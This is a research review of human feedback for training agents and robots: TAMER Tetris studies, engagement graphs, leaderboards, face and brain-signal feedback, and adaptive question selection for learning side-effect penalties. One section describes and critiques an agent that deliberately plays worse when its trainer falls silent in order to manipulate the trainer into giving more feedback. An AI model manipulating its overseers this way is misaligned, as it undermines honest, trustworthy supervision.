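Four buttons are a lot for someone who already gives little feedback. Knox and colleagues proposed replacing them with speech and using pitch and loudness to tell whether a comment is about the past or the plan. Tarakli (2026) proposes ECLAIR, a framework for interpreting the varied spoken feedback children give when teaching a robot. Speech would let an owner say "not so close to the vase", which gives guidance and names the hazard as well as expressing the judgment that a key press would convey. Tarakli also found that positive views of a robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. Liking a robot could make its owner more willing to correct it or more reluctant to hurt its feelings, so researchers still need to measure what fraction of harmful moves draw disapproval.

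Announcements could make that measurement much easier. Instead of staging about 80 collisions, a researcher could have the robot announce 80 harmful moves, mixed in with harmless ones, and carry out none of the harmful ones. The researcher would have to keep trainers from noticing that the robot never carried them out. Once they noticed, they would have no reason to object, and the experiment itself would cause a fall in recorded disapproval.

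## Keeping trainers giving feedback as a session goes on

A trainer who objects to every harmful move in the first ten minutes may be giving no feedback after an hour. Researchers have tried to prevent this by showing trainers graphs of the agent's progress, making the agent play worse when they stop giving feedback, and having them compete. Others have tried reading people's faces or brain activity, without requiring a key press. Most of these experiments measured how much feedback people gave and how well the agent performed, so readers often have to infer whether a design brings back disapproval or mostly adds praise.

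### Graphs above a Tetris board

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, had people train a TAMER agent to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. They recruited 70 people and analysed 51, leaving out those who never started or who returned under the wrong ID. Of the 51, 16 saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move.

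The program measured uncertainty by how unfamiliar the board was. It described each board with 46 numbers and found the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. It then calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to those boards, nearest first. If the distances are 2, 3 and 4, U is 2.6. When the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the judged ones at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 2 and 3 and U falls to 1.05. Approval and disapproval lower the bar equally.

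The table's figures for time, moves and key presses are averages relative to the group with no graph. Presses per move is a group's average number of key presses divided by its average number of moves.

| Graph | Time spent | Moves watched | Key presses | Presses per move | Lines per game at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 2.2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1,242 |
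| Uncertainty | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 645 |

The graph of lines cleared kept people training longer, but they responded to a much smaller share of the agent's moves. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), the first report of the experiment, explains that trainers could make the pieces fall faster. The group with this graph watched about 2.6 times as many moves per minute as the group with no graph, which left less time to judge each one. Their agents may also have needed less correction.

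The uncertainty graph had the largest effect on feedback, which fell off much more slowly than in the other groups. Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests. Under a stricter two-tailed test, the rise to 3.9 times the key presses would still be significant, but the rise to 1.7 times would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

The group that pressed the keys most trained the worst agents, although neither graph's effect on the final score was statistically significant (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for lines cleared). Li and colleagues suspected that some trainers pressed keys just to bring the uncertainty bar down. To test this, they added random approvals and disapprovals to the logs of trainers who had seen no graph, on a share of the moves that had drawn no response. With random feedback on 25% of those moves, the agents' average uncertainty and final scores came close to those of the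 real uncertainty group. After the first 400 moves, a 50% share matched the uncertainty better, so people may have become more careless once the agent stopped improving. Random pressing could therefore explain the poor scores, but the simulation can't confirm that people pressed at random.

Trainers in the uncertainty group who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to train worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they were quicker to press a key when the agent looked unsure. The researchers tested 24 correlations of this kind, so the result needs to be replicated.

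### What careless key presses do to a penalty

The trainer in the earlier 1,000-move example objected to 12.5 of the 50 harmful moves and never praised anything. With silence counted as "safe", the penalty for breaking the vase was 2.5. If an uncertainty graph leads this trainer to press a random key after a quarter of the moves that would otherwise have received no feedback, the harmful moves draw about 17 disapprovals and their average penalty rises to 3.4.

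About 119 harmless moves also draw disapproval, which gives harmless moves an average penalty of 1.25. The short route's total penalty is now about 15.7, with 6 for its moves, 6.25 in disapproval for the five harmless ones and 3.4 for the vase. The detour's total is 10 plus 12.5, or 22.5. Before the extra presses, the totals were 8.5 for the short route and 10 for the detour, so the robot now has a stronger reason to break the vase, even though counting only disapprovals would suggest an improvement.

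An uncertainty graph could still help with hazards that the robot meets late. When the robot first enters the bedroom, it is far from any situation that its owner has judged, so the bar would be tall and might make a tired owner look up. The owner would need a way to lower the bar without judging the move, such as a third key meaning "I saw it and have no opinion". Li and colleagues conclude that encouraging feedback helps only if trainers don't feel forced to judge moves they have no strong feelings about.

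A graph of task performance has a different problem, which is that it may distort the owner's feedback. Li and colleagues sum up their results as "you get what you measure". If the graph shows how quickly the cup arrives, the ten-move detour will look like a decline, and the owner may start disapproving of the route that spares the vase. A more suitable graph might show how many staged collisions and how many harmless moves the owner has objected to, so that the owner can't improve the score by staying silent or pressing carelessly. This design is a suggestion, and it would need a trial to show whether it keeps people watching.

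### An agent that plays worse when its trainer goes quiet

In the second experiment of *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues used the agent's play to get the trainer's attention. They reasoned that, just as pupils can misbehave to get attention, an agent that plays badly whenever feedback drops might train its trainer to give more.

The program kept two running totals. After each Tetris move, it multiplied both by 0.2, added 1 to the second, and added 1 to the first only if the trainer had responded. Dividing the first by the second gave a feedback frequency that depended mostly on the last few moves. If a trainer had been responding to every move, one silence cut the frequency from 1 to 0.2, and a second cut it to 0.04. If the trainer responded after the first silence instead, the frequency rose to 0.84.

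The agent then ranked its possible moves by predicted feedback. It chose at random among the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. The lower the frequency, the more likely it was to make one of the poorer moves.

Thirty people trained this agent, and 19 trained one that always made its top-rated move. Another 30 trained an agent whose bad play depended on the silences of a matched trainer from the first group. This third group was meant to separate the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play that responds to the trainer.

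Across all the trainers Knox and colleagues analysed, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The agents that always made their top-rated move learned significantly better than the other two kinds (p = 0.015 and 0.024), even though every agent played its best during the tests.

Knox and colleagues found a difference in feedback only after restricting the analysis to trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines a game. They reasoned that worse moves hardly stand out when the agent already plays badly. This left groups of 10, 16 and 10 trainers. Trainers whose agents reacted to silence gave more feedback than those whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and selecting people by how their training turned out can itself create differences. Later papers, including the 2013 report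 on the Tetris graphs, cite the experiment as showing that such agents draw more feedback, but the evidence is weaker than those citations suggest.

Approval still outweighed disapproval in every group, including those whose agents made bad moves on purpose. The published comparison doesn't show whether the bad moves narrowed the gap.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agents learned less. People may have become frustrated and judged less carefully, or feedback on poor moves may have been less useful, because an agent playing Tetris mainly needs to tell the best move from the next best. A penalty function, by contrast, learns most from judgments of harmful moves, so a robot that behaves badly would at least produce the right kind of example, though it would also cause damage.

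### Bad behaviour when there is something to break

Suppose that 5% of a household robot's moves are harmful, and that its owner objects to 90% of the harmful ones in the first 500 moves and 10% in the next 500. The owner then objects to 25 of the 50 harmful moves. If silence counts as "safe", the penalty is 5, which is enough to make the robot go around the armchair.

If the robot reacts to the owner's silence by making three times as many harmful moves in the second half, the total rises from 50 to 100. If the owner remains just as inattentive, there are 30 objections and the penalty the robot learns falls to 3. The penalty would stay above 4 only if the extra harmful moves raised the owner's response rate in the second half from 10% to more than 23%. The Tetris results give little reason to expect such an increase.

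The rule would also make the robot keep behaving badly in front of attentive owners who had seen nothing wrong. An owner who objects to 90% of the harmful moves but praises only a fifth of the harmless ones would leave about three moves in four unanswered, and the feedback frequency would be 0.2 or lower after each of those.

One way to avoid the damage is to confine the bad behaviour to a simulation. The real robot would work as well as it could, while a simulated copy on the owner's tablet drove into simulated vases. If the simulated room was similar enough to the real one, the owner's disapproval could raise the penalty for hitting the real vase. But somebody has to put the vase into the simulation and make it breakable, so the method covers only hazards somebody has already thought of. The owner's feedback is most valuable for hazards nobody has anticipated.

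Another way is to limit the robot to harmless errors, such as stopping short of the table. The robot cannot identify these errors itself, because until somebody disapproves, its penalty for breaking the vase is zero, the same as for stopping short. A person would have to choose the errors, and the program would have to keep the resulting disapproval out of the penalty function, or the robot would learn that stopping short is a severe side effect. These errors might bring back the owner's attention, but they would not teach the robot anything about the vase. Having the robot announce actions without carrying them out, as suggested earlier for measuring disapproval, could do both.

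Knox and colleagues warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer "should not necessarily use that power", because giving feedback takes effort. They suggest that a more sophisticated agent might call for attention only when it is unsure of its decisions. But the household robot is confident about the short route, so under this rule it would not call for attention there.

### Competing with other trainers

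People may give more feedback if they can see how their agents compare with other people's. *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues), the first report of an experiment with 85 participants, found that this comparison led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The full article, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018), distinguishes two versions of the comparison. A leaderboard of agents' scores increased people's engagement and improved the agents. When the researchers also sent each trainer their agent's standing relative to the others, more people trained for longer and the agents improved further.

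Results on the decline in feedback were less encouraging in a larger experiment. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, Li and colleagues had visitors aged 6 to 72 train agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros for up to 15 minutes. Groups of up to four people, usually family or friends, trained in the same room, each with their own agent. Of 561 participants, 498 gave usable data. Every trainer saw a graph of the agent's past scores, and just over half also saw a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of their group.

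Feedback rose at first and then dropped steeply in all the groups. Trainers with a leaderboard seemed to give slightly more feedback in the first 1,000 steps, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every group had a graph of past scores, which did not prevent the decline, though the decline might have been steeper without it. Competition improved the agents' final performance, most of all for the best trainers.

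The museum data are unusual because they contain nearly as much disapproval as approval, with 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative key presses (52% positive). Some of the disapproval came from trainers changing their minds about what they wanted. After teaching Mario to run to the right, many tried to teach him to pick up mushrooms, and first had to break his habit of running past them.

Competition doesn't appear to have increased disapproval. Li and colleagues tested a guessing program that drew its answers in proportion to the mix of approval and disapproval in the data, so the mix can be roughly estimated from the program's success rates. By that estimate, praise made up about 52% and 58% of key presses in the two groups with a leaderboard, and 50% and 42% in the two without. Agents in the competitive groups ended up playing better and may have earned the extra praise. Even so, an owner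 who wanted more objections to broken vases would have little reason to set up a leaderboard, and one that ranked robots by delivery speed would favour the route through the vase.

Members of a household could share one robot instead. Suppose that each of two people objects to 40% of harmful moves while fresh and 10% when tired. If they take turns and each stops before tiring, they object to 40% of harmful moves throughout, and the two routes tie again. If they watch together for the whole session, at least one objects to 64% of harmful moves in the first half and 19% in the second, which gives a penalty of about 4.2 and makes the detour narrowly better. This assumes that they respond independently, but two people watching together may each leave it to the other to object. They may also disagree about what counts as damage, so the log should record who pressed the key.

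### Reading faces

If people tire of pressing keys, a camera might pick up their reactions instead. Li and colleagues filmed the museum trainers' faces and told roughly half the trainers that the agent would also learn from their expressions. It actually learned only from the keys, because the researchers could not yet process faces accurately enough in real time.

Afterwards, they trained a neural network to predict, from two seconds of video centred on a key press, which key the trainer had pressed. They tested it only on people whose videos it had not been trained on. Guessing would be right about half the time.

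| Group | Approval recognised | Disapproval recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told to use their faces | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told to use their faces | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Without a leaderboard, the network recognised disapproval somewhat better than approval, but with one it recognised approval better. Both instructions and competition made people's faces more expressive. Competition improved recognition of approval by 13 or 14 percentage points, but recognition of disapproval by only one or two.

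These figures would cause trouble for a penalty function because most of a household robot's moves are harmless. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 moves are harmful, that the owner looks disapproving after those and approving after the rest, and that a camera reads the owner's face after every move with the accuracy of the best group. The program would correctly flag about 38 harmful moves and wrongly flag about 200 harmless ones, so only one flagged move in six would be harmful.

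The average penalty would be 7.5 for a harmful move and 2.1 for a harmless one. As with careless key presses, the penalties on harmless moves add up along the longer route. Penalties would total 24 on the short route and 31 on the detour, so the robot would take the short route and break the vase.

The program could correct for this by subtracting the average penalty for harmless moves from every penalty. The vase's penalty would then be 5.4, and the robot would take the detour. With the accuracy of the group that used only keys, the corrected penalty would be 3.1, which is too small. The correction also requires an estimate of how often the program misreads this owner, which might come from comparing the owner's facial expressions with their key presses early in the session, before the owner tires.

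A more basic limitation of the museum experiment is that the network processed faces only around key presses, when the trainer had already formed a judgment and acted on it. We therefore can't tell from these data what a tired trainer's face shows when they see something go wrong and press nothing, which is when a robot would need the camera. Li and colleagues also note that someone may smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

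To test whether an agent could learn from faces, the researchers replayed the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In the group with the best recognition, the agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 for perfect guesses. In the other three groups, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback.

Making faces on purpose may be tiring too. The researchers gave participants no practice beforehand because they worried that participants would get tired of expressing emotions. If a method works best when people exaggerate their expressions, the feedback it collects may therefore decline over a session, as it does with key presses.

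### Reading blood flow in the brain

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid relying on deliberate signals from trainers. They recorded 25 people using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the brain and measures changes in blood flow. In some tasks, the participants watched an agent move a block with a robot arm, land a spacecraft or fly a cartoon bird through gaps between pipes. In others, they controlled the agent themselves. Each task lasted two to five minutes.

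While people watched, the agent played well until the program made it fail at a random point. The researchers then trained models on the brain recordings to tell good behaviour from bad. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of bad moments a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Models trained on several people and tested on other data from the same people averaged 0.67 for two categories, where chance would give 0.50, and 0.46 for three (good, poor and worst), where chance would give 0.33.

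The models did little or no better than chance on people they had not been trained on. With two categories, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54. Calibrating with a fifth of the new person's data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. An owner would therefore have to sit through many examples of good and bad behaviour before the headband was of any use, and even then its signal would be far less reliable than a key press.

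The labels in this study describe the agent's performance rather than the viewer's opinion of it, so a model may have picked up surprise, boredom or closer attention. The published scores don't show whether it recognised bad behaviour better than good. In the robot task, the worst behaviour included easy-to-notice mistakes such as jerky movements and dropping or throwing the block. A robot that drives smoothly into a vase might provoke no reaction until the vase breaks. The blood-flow signal also lags by five to seven seconds, so the program would have to work out which of the robot's last few moves caused the reaction.

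Santaniello and colleagues also describe error-related potentials, electrical signals that occur when the brain perceives an error. Other researchers have used them to correct robots. An error signal suits a penalty function better than a general measure of the robot's performance does, but these potentials are brief and easily disturbed by interference.

The headband study measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. People rated controlling the agent as more demanding than watching it on nearly every scale. This comparison doesn't show that watching with a headband is easier than watching with two keys. The sessions also lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show how workload changes over an hour.

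Participants called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", and the researchers suggest that low engagement may have weakened the signals. The scores support this only in part. With three categories, the models scored 0.35 when people watched the bird and 0.51 when they steered it, but in the other two tasks the models did slightly better when people watched. If boredom does weaken the signal, a headband may also detect less from an owner who has stopped pressing keys because the robot's deliveries have become dull.

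## Asking for judgments instead of waiting for them

Cameras and headbands are used to infer judgments that the trainer never expressed. Asking is simpler. Before some of its moves, the robot can stop, show the trainer the move it is considering and wait for a yes or no. The program then logs approval, disapproval or no answer, and it can store no answer as a refusal rather than an approval. Because each question is about a specific move, the program doesn't have to guess which move a late key press was about. The robot can also ask about driving into a vase without touching it.

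People also seem to respond more when prompted, as Coroiu and colleagues' participants did. The people who had to judge every move the dog made showed no skew towards praise.

The program has to decide how to treat refusals, just as it does with silence. If it counts them as "safe", the penalty falls as the trainer tires, but if it leaves them out, the penalty can stay steady.

Dropping refusals works only if they are unrelated to the answer the trainer would have given. A trainer who dislikes criticising the robot may skip the questions that call for a no. Suppose 70 of every 100 questions about hitting a vase on a bare floor call for a no, and each no counts as a penalty of 10. If this trainer skips 80% of those and answers the rest, 14 noes and 30 yeses remain, and the average penalty falls from 7 to about 3.2, below the 4 needed to send the robot round the armchair. A trainer can also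 avoid criticising the robot by saying yes to everything, which leaves no refusals to notice.

### What each kind of answer records

A robot can ask for more than a yes or a no. The short conference paper *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) compares several forms of human feedback, along with letting the robot explore by itself, as ways to learn a penalty function. It reports that the approach reduced side effects in three test domains. The forms of feedback were not interchangeable, because each had its own bias.

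The rules that Anand and Saisubramanian use to turn answers into labels show how such biases arise. Suppose the robot is next to a vase on a carpet and plans to move forward. This would break the vase, a mild side effect with a true penalty of 5. Moving left, right or back would do no harm.

| Form of answer | What the trainer does | Penalties the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, strict trainer | Rejects "forward" | Forward 10 |
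| Approval, lenient trainer | Accepts "forward" | Forward 0 |
| Approval with a severity label | Rejects "forward" and marks it mild | Forward 5 |
| Correction | Steers the robot left | Left 0; forward, right and back 10 |
| Ranking "forward" against "left" | Picks "left" | Left 0, forward 10 |
| Ranking "left" against "right" | Picks either one at random | One of them 0, the other 10 |
| Demonstration | Shows a move to the left | Forward 10 |

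Corrections and rankings both teach the robot that breaking the vase is harmful, but they also lead the program to treat harmless moves as harmful. After a correction, the program assumes that every move except the trainer's choice was unacceptable, so one correction puts a severe penalty on two harmless moves. If one of those moves lies on the detour, the total penalty is 20 for the detour and 16 for the short route, and the robot breaks the vase. With rankings, the four moves make six pairs, and only three include the harmful move. In each of the other three, the program labels a harmless move as severe. If the trainer has to rank two harmful moves, the program marks one of them as acceptable.

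These formats could still help with a trainer who is reluctant to criticise. The trainer can rank actions without saying that any of them was bad, and steering the robot left may feel more like helping than scolding. A severity label lets the trainer object gently, and a mild penalty of 5 is enough to justify a detour of four extra moves, though not six. This is a guess about people, and Anand and Saisubramanian's comparisons of formats can't test it, because their simulated trainer by definition picks only among the safe actions and so never lets a harmful one pass out of kindness.

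In those comparisons, corrections reduced side effects with the fewest questions but required constant supervision. Approval needed many more questions, and adding severity labels made little difference. Rankings alone did worse than corrections, but both approval and rankings improved a good deal when combined with corrections. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task. The argument for letting the program choose formats as it goes is that nobody could know the best order in advance.

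### Choosing where to ask

Anand and Saisubramanian first posted adaptive feedback selection in December 2024. In each round, the scheme selects which states to ask about and then which kind of answer to request.

To choose the states, the program first sorts them into clusters by their features. This assumes that side effects are tied to particular features and don't occur at random. In the vase simulation there are three clusters: no vase, a vase on a hard floor and a vase on a carpet. The clusters start with equal weights, and after each round a cluster gains weight if the trainer's answers there differed from the program's predictions. The program draws states from each cluster in proportion to its weight, with a minimum of one, so weights of 10%, 30% and 60% give one, three and six states in a round of ten.

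Asking for judgments helps with rare hazards. A trainer who waits to object may be tired by the time the robot first encounters the lamp in the bedroom. A program that samples every cluster can request a judgment about the lamp in the first round, but only if the robot's features distinguish the lamp from empty floor.

Asking where harm is likely also makes the answers more trustworthy. If a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, an objection to a move is right half the time overall. Next to a vase, where one move in four is harmful, an objection is right about 86% of the time.

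The program measures the difference between answers and predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) log(p(l) / q(l))

where l runs over the three labels (no side effect, mild and severe), p(l) is the share of a state's actions that carry label l in the feedback, and q(l) is the share the program had predicted. Suppose it predicted that all four moves were harmless, and the trainer then marked one as severe. The predicted shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the feedback shares are 75%, 0% and 25%. Anand et al. use this example in the longer version of the paper, published in February 2026. Taken literally, the divergence is infinite, because it divides by a predicted share of zero. A working program has to replace the zeros with something small. With 1% in place of each zero, the divergence is about 0.60, against 0.02 for a state where the feedback confirms the prediction.

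Comparing shares can miss errors that the 2024 version, which compared labels action by action, would detect. If the trainer marks "left" as severe and the program had predicted "right" instead, the shares match exactly and the divergence is zero. The divergence would then give the program no reason to ask about that state again, though its predictions are wrong for two of the four moves.

The 2024 version also left unanswered questions marked "safe", whereas the 2026 algorithm starts with random labels, though its worked example still shows unjudged moves as harmless. Neither a "safe" label nor a random one represents a refusal well, and it would be cleaner to train the classifier only on moves that somebody has judged.

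### Choosing what kind of answer to request

For the chosen states, the program picks the format f with the highest score on

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person responds to a request in format f, and C(f) is the time or effort it takes them. V_f is the divergence between the feedback and the program's predictions after the program has trained on that feedback. The square root favours formats the person has seldom used. In it, t is the current round number, n_f is the number of answers received in format f, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Anand et al. kept the formula unchanged in 2026.

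In the printed formula, a larger V_f lowers the score. This is surprising because both versions call V_f the information gain and describe the chosen format as the most informative one, which suggests that a larger V_f should raise the score. One can make sense of the formula by reading V_f as the error left after training, so that a format scores well if the classifier can learn from it. But anyone who implements the method has to choose between these readings, because they can lead to different formats.

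In an invented example, the robot is in round 20 and has had ten answers in each of two formats, approval and corrections. Approval takes 1 unit of effort and leaves an error, V_f, of 0.5, while corrections take 3 units and leave an error of 0.1. The person responds to 90% of requests in either format. Approval scores 0.9 / (0.5 × 1) = 1.8 and corrections score 0.9 / (0.1 × 3) = 3.0. The square-root term adds about 0.55 to both, so the robot asks for corrections. If the score were multiplied by V_f instead of divided by it, the robot would ask for approval.

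### Results in four simulations

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the scheme in 2024 on a robot crossing a city, a robot among vases, a robot pushing a box past hazard zones and the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road with ten lanes of cars. A program answered the questions in every domain except Freeway, which used recordings of people's play and eye movements. They compared the scheme with several alternatives, including always choosing the format that took the least effort and always choosing the one the person was most likely to answer. The scheme caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less.

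Avoiding that damage made it perform worse on the task. The table shows the average cost of reaching the goal, where lower is better.

| Robot | City | Vases | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Knows every side effect | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| Adaptive selection, 2024 version | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| Adaptive selection, 2026 version | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

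Both versions conclude that the scheme doesn't substantially affect the task. That is fair for box pushing, but in the city the 2026 robot's task cost was 79% higher than that of a robot with no knowledge of side effects and 26% higher than that of one with full knowledge. The gap could arise because the robot learned to avoid harmless moves, as would be expected from corrections and rankings. The 2024 figure for the city has a standard error of nearly 14, so the change between versions may be noise.

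The questioning budget in these results was 400 units. If each question uses one unit, that is 400 questions. In the study where fatigue was severe, people comparing videos of an assistive robot made about 41 comparisons in half an hour. At that pace, 400 would take nearly five hours. Yes-or-no questions are faster, but few owners would answer 400 of them. In 2026, the researchers therefore added a rule that ends the questioning once the predictions match the answers closely enough. With this rule, the robot asked fewer questions and performed about as well.

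### Thirty people and a robot arm

The 2026 version also reports a study in which Anand, Saisubramanian and three co-authors had 30 people teach a robot arm to put a plush toy and a rigid box into bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object with the box counted as a severe side effect, while hitting a fragile object with the toy or a sturdy one with the box counted as mild. Each person taught the arm under four questioning schemes, in varying order. They answered some questions on a screen that showed the arm's moves in simulation, and others by pushing the real arm to a safe position.

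| Questioning scheme | Average penalty | Standard error | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Choice by the person's estimated reliability | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive format, random states | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

Choosing the states well and mixing formats both made a large difference. The lead over the reliability-based scheme is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of 1.21. The workload results are weaker still. The researchers conclude that adaptive selection helps reduce workload, but the only schemes that differed significantly were the random-state and reliability-based ones. Approval was significantly less demanding than demonstration (2.11 against 2.62), and no other pair of formats differed reliably.

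The study provides little evidence about leniency. The researchers had decided which collisions counted as side effects and showed participants examples of safe and harmful behaviour, whereas an owner has to decide alone whether a scratch on the table matters. The participants also didn't own any of the objects, so they had less to lose by saying yes, and perhaps less reason to worry about the robot's feelings.

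### When the trainer stops answering

Adaptive selection assumes that ψ never changes and that every answer is immediate and accurate. Asking the trainer directly removes most of the delay, but people still misjudge some actions and often respond less as a session goes on. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a classification drawn from 141 papers, includes a person's level of exhaustion in the state in which they give feedback. A ψ that doesn't depend on this state can't describe the person in the 2026 article's opening example, who corrects the robot in detail near a fragile vase but gives only quick approvals during routine movements.

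The robot-arm study couldn't reveal a change in ψ, because participants rated how likely they were to respond at the start of the session, after four practice questions in each format. Sessions lasted about an hour, but the published results don't compare early refusals with late ones.

Suppose the trainer in the invented example gets tired of steering the robot and now answers only 30% of requests for corrections, but still answers 90% of yes-or-no questions. With the true ψ, corrections would score 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0 plus the square root, and approval would win with 1.8. The robot should switch when the response rate for corrections falls below 54%. A robot still using the old ψ of 0.9 keeps asking for corrections. Twenty more requests cost 60 units and bring six answers, at 10 units each. Twenty yes-or-no questions would have cost 20 units and brought 18 answers.

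Refusals don't make the program ask less, either. Every request uses up budget, answered or not, but the program updates V_f and n_f only when it gets an answer. Because t keeps rising, each refusal leaves that format's score slightly higher. If the trainer stops answering altogether, the program will use a remaining budget of 300 units on 100 unanswered requests.

The simplest fix is to estimate ψ from the last ten requests in each format and switch formats when the trainer has answered five or fewer. A trainer who answers 30% of the time would trigger the switch in about 95% of sets of ten requests, and one who still answers 90% of the time would trigger it in about 0.2%. The robot would then rely on yes-or-no questions when the trainer was tired. These take the least effort to answer, which also makes them the easiest to answer without looking.

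### When the trainer says yes to everything

Adaptive selection handles a generous trainer worse than a silent one. Suppose the trainer approves every move the robot asks about, including the one that breaks the vase. The classifier soon predicts "no side effect" everywhere, which matches the feedback, so V_f for approval shrinks towards zero. If it falls to 0.01, approval scores 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, far above the 3.0 for corrections. The formula therefore favours yes-or-no questions for a trainer whose approval is uninformative. Once the predictions match the answers in every state, the stopping rule ends the questioning before the budget runs out, leaving the penalty for breaking the vase at zero.

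If V_f were the numerator, the score for approval would shrink instead, and the robot would try another format. The stopping rule would still have to change, because the answers can match the predictions without being true. The 2026 article describes biased feedback as an open problem and suggests correcting for it in future work.

### Fitting a reliability to each kind of answer

Correcting for a biased trainer means first measuring how far to trust their answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, estimated this separately for each type of feedback. The reliability-based scheme in the robot-arm study came from their work. They model a person's choice between two routes, A and B, as

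P(A) = e^(β·r(A)) / (e^(β·r(A)) + e^(β·r(B)))

where r is the total reward of a route and β is the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they nearly always choose the better route.

Suppose a distracted owner, asked to compare the two routes to the living room, picks the one through the vase by mistake. The robot is considering two possibilities, that the owner minds the broken vase (a penalty of 10) or doesn't mind at all. If the robot assumes that β is 1, this one answer multiplies the odds that the owner doesn't mind by about 400. If it assumes that β is 0.1, so that an owner who minds would pick the wrong route about 35% of the time, the answer multiplies those odds by only 1.7.

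Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a bad choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains a best fit at any β, and a low value only makes the robot less confident. The researchers advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

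To estimate β, they gave people four goals that the robot already knew and asked for feedback on five questions about each, then asked five questions about the unknown goal. In simulated grids with 1,000 candidate reward functions, the fitted β worked much better than the usual default of 1 when the simulated person was very unreliable, and nearly as well as the true value. They report that it also helped in a study with real people, and when people's errors were systematic rather than random.

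The best kind of question depends on β too. The robot learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less when they were reliable. Ghosal and colleagues therefore argue against the common practice of starting every robot on demonstrations and refining with comparisons later.

Like SABL's single error rate, a single β per format can't describe leniency. The program can still use calibration, by mixing in questions about planned moves that an independent judge has already rated and counting how often the trainer approves the harmful ones.

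Suppose a trainer approves 60% of harmful moves and rejects only 2% of harmless ones. The robot asks ten times about hitting vases on a bare floor and gets six approvals and four rejections. Taking the majority label would set the penalty at 0, and averaging the answers would set it at 4, which makes the routes tie. But this trainer is about 8,000 times as likely to give those answers if the collisions are harmful as if they are harmless, so the robot can set the full penalty of 10. The 8,000 figure assumes that the ten answers are independent, so it overstates the evidence if the same person answers them in a row. Even so, four rejections would be hard to explain if the collisions were harmless, because this trainer almost never rejects harmless moves.

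Calibration uses up some of the trainer's patience before the robot has learned anything about their home. Ghosal and colleagues asked four calibration questions for every real one. A household robot could reuse the results, but they go out of date. A reliability estimate fitted to a fresh trainer will be too high for the same person an hour later, and overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Spreading the calibration questions, whose answers are known, over the session would let the program track the change and check whether the trainer was still answering at all.
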